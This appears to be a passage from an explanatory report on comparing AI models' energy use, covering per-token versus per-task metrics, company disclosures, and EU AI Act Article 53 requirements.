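X uses the least energy per token but generates more than 12 times as much text as the others. Y uses the least energy per query but usually fails. Z uses the most energy per token but the least per solved task.

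Differences in length this large are common now that many models reason at length before answering. Jegham and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 0.84 Wh for a short question and 3.49 Wh in its "extended thinking" mode. The visible answer was the same length in both cases, and the extra energy came from the time the model took before answering.

Comparisons per token don't account for the length of a model's answers. The Green Software Foundation's leaderboard, *Carbon-Efficient AI for a Sustainable Future*, lists models by tokens per kWh and emissions per 1,000 tokens. The Sustainable AI Group's dashboard assigns every model the same number of tokens, though the group states that real results will also depend on how much each model writes. Fowler and colleagues use the number of tokens each model actually wrote, so their figures include the energy used to write long answers.

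A model can lower its energy per token by adding filler. Suppose reading a question takes 20 mWh and writing each token takes 1 mWh. A 20-token answer uses 40 mWh, or 2 mWh per token. Padding it to 200 tokens raises the total to 220 mWh but lowers the energy per token to 1.1 mWh.

Energy per token is useful for comparing chips or serving software that run the same model, because the answers are then the same length. Energy per solved task is usually better for choosing between models. But it is energy divided by accuracy, so it has the same faults as the plain ratio, and anyone who publishes it should also publish the accuracy and the energy per query.

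### What developers disclose

The largest companies have published very little on energy use. According to *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh, and Google gave 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt.

These figures don't show that Gemini is more efficient, because an average and a median can be far apart. If nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth uses 5 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh but the average is 0.68 Wh.

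Neither figure is much help in judging how much energy agentic work takes. Vals estimates that an average task on Kimi K3 used about 790 Wh, more than 2,000 times Altman's figure for a query.

In September 2026, Heatmap reported that no AI company had published how its models compare with one another on energy. Companies can already do so through AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal*, which lets the developer of a closed model run the standard test on its own machines and upload the logs without publishing how the model works. The public has to trust those logs.

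Some smaller companies disclose more. In October 2026, Berget AI, a Swedish company that runs open models for its customers, began showing them the estimated emissions of each request. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) gives emissions of about 0.4 grams for a typical request to Kimi K3 in Sweden and 3.2 grams on identical hardware in Texas. The company hopes other providers will adopt the method so that buyers can compare providers.

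Fowler and colleagues note that a US bill introduced in March 2026 would require data centres to report their energy use and environmental impact. Totals for whole data centres would not be enough to compare models, because one data centre may run many of them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but does not have to publish the energy figures. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues were therefore wrong to say that Article 53 requires providers to publish their energy use.

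The duty is also loosely defined. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The Act doesn't specify whether the figure should cover training, use or both, though it lists energy among the details of how the model was developed, which suggests training. The European Commission can set measurement methods that would make the figures comparable.

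Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's category meant for the most capable models. Under the Act's original timetable, the requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing it in August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers must prepare separate documentation for companies that build products on their models, but the Act doesn't require it to include energy use. A company choosing between two commercial models therefore has no right under the Act to see either model's energy figure.
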